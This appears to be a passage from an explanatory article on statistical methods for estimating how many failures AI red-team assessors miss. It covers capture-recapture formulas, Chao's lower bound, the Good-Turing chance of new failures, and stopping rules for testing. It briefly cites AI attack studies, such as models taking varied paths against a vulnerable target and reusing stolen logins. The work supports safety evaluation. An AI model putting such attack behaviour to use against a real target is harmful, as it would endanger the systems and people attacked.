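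A stricter matching rule might leave only five findings in common. The estimated total would then be 60, of which the assessors found 30 and missed 30. If the stricter rule separates attacks that need different repairs, the two rules' estimates count different things. If it rejects matches only because the assessors worded the same attack differently, the estimate of 60 is wrong.

The estimate also becomes very imprecise when few findings match. Webster and Kemp treat the total as unknown and work out how probable each value is. For assessors who try to find everything, their approach puts the average number missed at about

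(*n*₁ − *m* + 1)(*n*₂ − *m* + 1) / *m*

With 10 findings in common, the estimated number of missed findings is about 7, with a standard deviation of 5. With 5 in common, it is 35, with a standard deviation of 24.

The result changes if each assessor stops at an agreed number of findings, as a contract might require, because the length of a list is then no evidence of how many failures there are. If the lists have five findings in common, the average number missed rises to 59, with a standard deviation of 51. Chapman's widely used correction gives only 25.

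A small overlap is a weak basis for estimating the total, as the cancer study shows. A person had found 13 contradictions in the papers. GPT-5 found six, one of those 13 and five that the person had missed. The simple formula gives 13 × 6 / 1, or 78 contradictions, but with only one in common, Webster and Kemp's approach can't give a standard deviation.

GPT-5 recognised 12 of the 13 contradictions when the researchers showed it only the passages that contained them. It had missed most of them earlier because it had to search whole papers. A red-team model may similarly overlook a failure in a long log but recognise it when shown the relevant lines.

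### Testing the assumptions

Capture-recapture assumes that every failure is equally easy to find, that one assessor finding a failure doesn't change another's chance of finding it, and that the target stays the same between searches.

Some failures are probably easier to find than others. In the peer-review study, GPT-4 made 11% of the comments that only one human reviewer of a Nature paper had made, but 32% of those that three or more had made. Assessors all notice the obvious problems, which increases their overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

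Suppose an assessor has an 80% chance of finding each of a system's 20 obvious failures and a 10% chance of finding each of its 40 obscure ones. Two assessors working separately would each find about 20 failures, with about 13 in common. The formula would give a total of about 30, half the true number.

Differences in skill can make the estimate too high. Suppose a system has 30 technical and 30 organisational failures. A red-team model finds 60% of the technical ones and 10% of the organisational ones, and the experts do the reverse. Each side finds 21, but on average they have only 3.6 in common, so the estimate is about 122, twice the true number. Separate estimates for the two kinds would come to 30 each, but each would depend on an average of 1.8 shared findings, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

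Models and people differ in what they comment on. On ICLR papers, GPT-4 commented on the implications of research about seven times as often as human reviewers, and on its novelty about a tenth as often. A total estimated from one model's list and one expert's could therefore be too high or too low, and the two lists alone aren't enough to tell which.

Using two runs of the same model doesn't solve the problem. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 attacks on the same target, so a single run is a poor guide to what it can find. Gemini Flash-Lite never reused stolen login details, so repeating its attack would not reveal failures that depend on reusing them, and an estimate based on the overlap between its runs would leave those failures out.

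Organisers can use known weaknesses to test whether assessors share blind spots. Suppose the target has 20 known weaknesses, and two assessors who haven't heard of them each find 10. If their searches were independent and the weaknesses equally easy to find, they would have about five in common. An overlap of eight or more would happen only about 1% of the time, and would suggest that some weaknesses are easier for both assessors to find. The test works only if the known weaknesses resemble the unknown ones.

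With many assessors, organisers can use a lower bound by the statistician Anne Chao, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) discusses in its work on gaps in machine-learning data. The bound allows some failures to be harder to find than others. For *t* assessors, the estimated minimum number missed is

((*t* − 1)/*t*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

where *f*₁ is the number of failures that exactly one assessor found and *f*₂ is the number that exactly two found. If ten assessors find 50 failures, 20 of them only once and 10 of them twice, they have probably missed at least 18 more. Missed matches usually inflate this figure by raising *f*₁ and lowering *f*₂.

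### The chance of seeing a new failure

A developer deciding whether to stop testing may care more about how soon users will meet an undiscovered failure than about how many remain. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like a search for new species. It uses a method by Alan Turing and I. J. Good to estimate the chance that the next test will reveal a new failure, dividing the number of failures seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 12 failures each appeared exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the estimate would be 1.2%, or about one in 83.

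A developer who recalculates the chance of a new failure after every session and stops at the first reassuring result will sometimes stop because of luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for setting an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it. The developer still needs a validity criterion and a rule for deciding whether a failure is new. One option in the paper is to count a failure as new if the repairs for earlier failures would not stop it, which is similar to matching findings by their fixes.

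Li and colleagues' basic method assumes that the test sessions are a random sample of real use. An extension corrects for known differences between the two, but red teamers choose attacks they expect to work, and nobody knows how often real users or attackers would try them. The method therefore suits a trial with ordinary users better than a typical red-team exercise.

If 3,000 independent tests reveal no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight sets of tests and concluded that they were large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

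### Carrying doubts into the final figure

Matching errors can bias an estimated total even when there are thousands of items. *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews* (2024) reports tests in which the simple formula, with no correction for these errors, gave totals 4% to 6% too low. One correction reduced the bias to less than 0.4%, but another made it worse in some scenarios, so organisers should test a correction on data with known matches before relying on it.

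When a red-team study has few findings, researchers can recalculate its results for each possible verdict. In the earlier example, the experts had 10 findings and the model had nine, with five in common. Suppose one of the model's four new findings is in dispute, with a 70% chance of being valid, and one of the five matches is doubtful, with an 80% chance of being right. If that match is wrong, the model's finding still counts as valid because reviewers have accepted it separately. The last column gives one standard deviation, calculated using Webster and Kemp's approach.

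| Disputed finding | Doubtful match | Probability | Model's precision | Model's recall | Experts' recall | Estimated total failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Same | 56% | 75% | 9/14 = 64% | 10/14 = 71% | 20 ± 6 |
| Invalid | Same | 24% | 67% | 8/13 = 62% | 10/13 = 77% | 18 ± 5 |
| Valid | Different | 14% | 75% | 9/15 = 60% | 10/15 = 67% | 26 ± 10 |
| Invalid | Different | 6% | 67% | 8/14 = 57% | 10/14 = 71% | 23 ± 8 |

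The experts lead in every row, but only by one or two findings. Weighting the rows by their probabilities gives a total of about 20 failures, with a standard deviation of 7. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of findings, not from the two doubtful decisions. The standard deviation leaves out any error that arises because some failures are easier to find than others, and that error could be larger than all the uncertainty covered by the table.

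When dozens of decisions are in doubt, a computer can choose an outcome for each at random, according to its probability, and recalculate the results thousands of times. It should make a single choice for all cases that depend on the same question. If six findings depend on whether leaking encrypted records counts as a failure, all six should be valid or all six invalid in each round. Choosing separately for each finding would let the uncertainties partly cancel out and make the final range too narrow.
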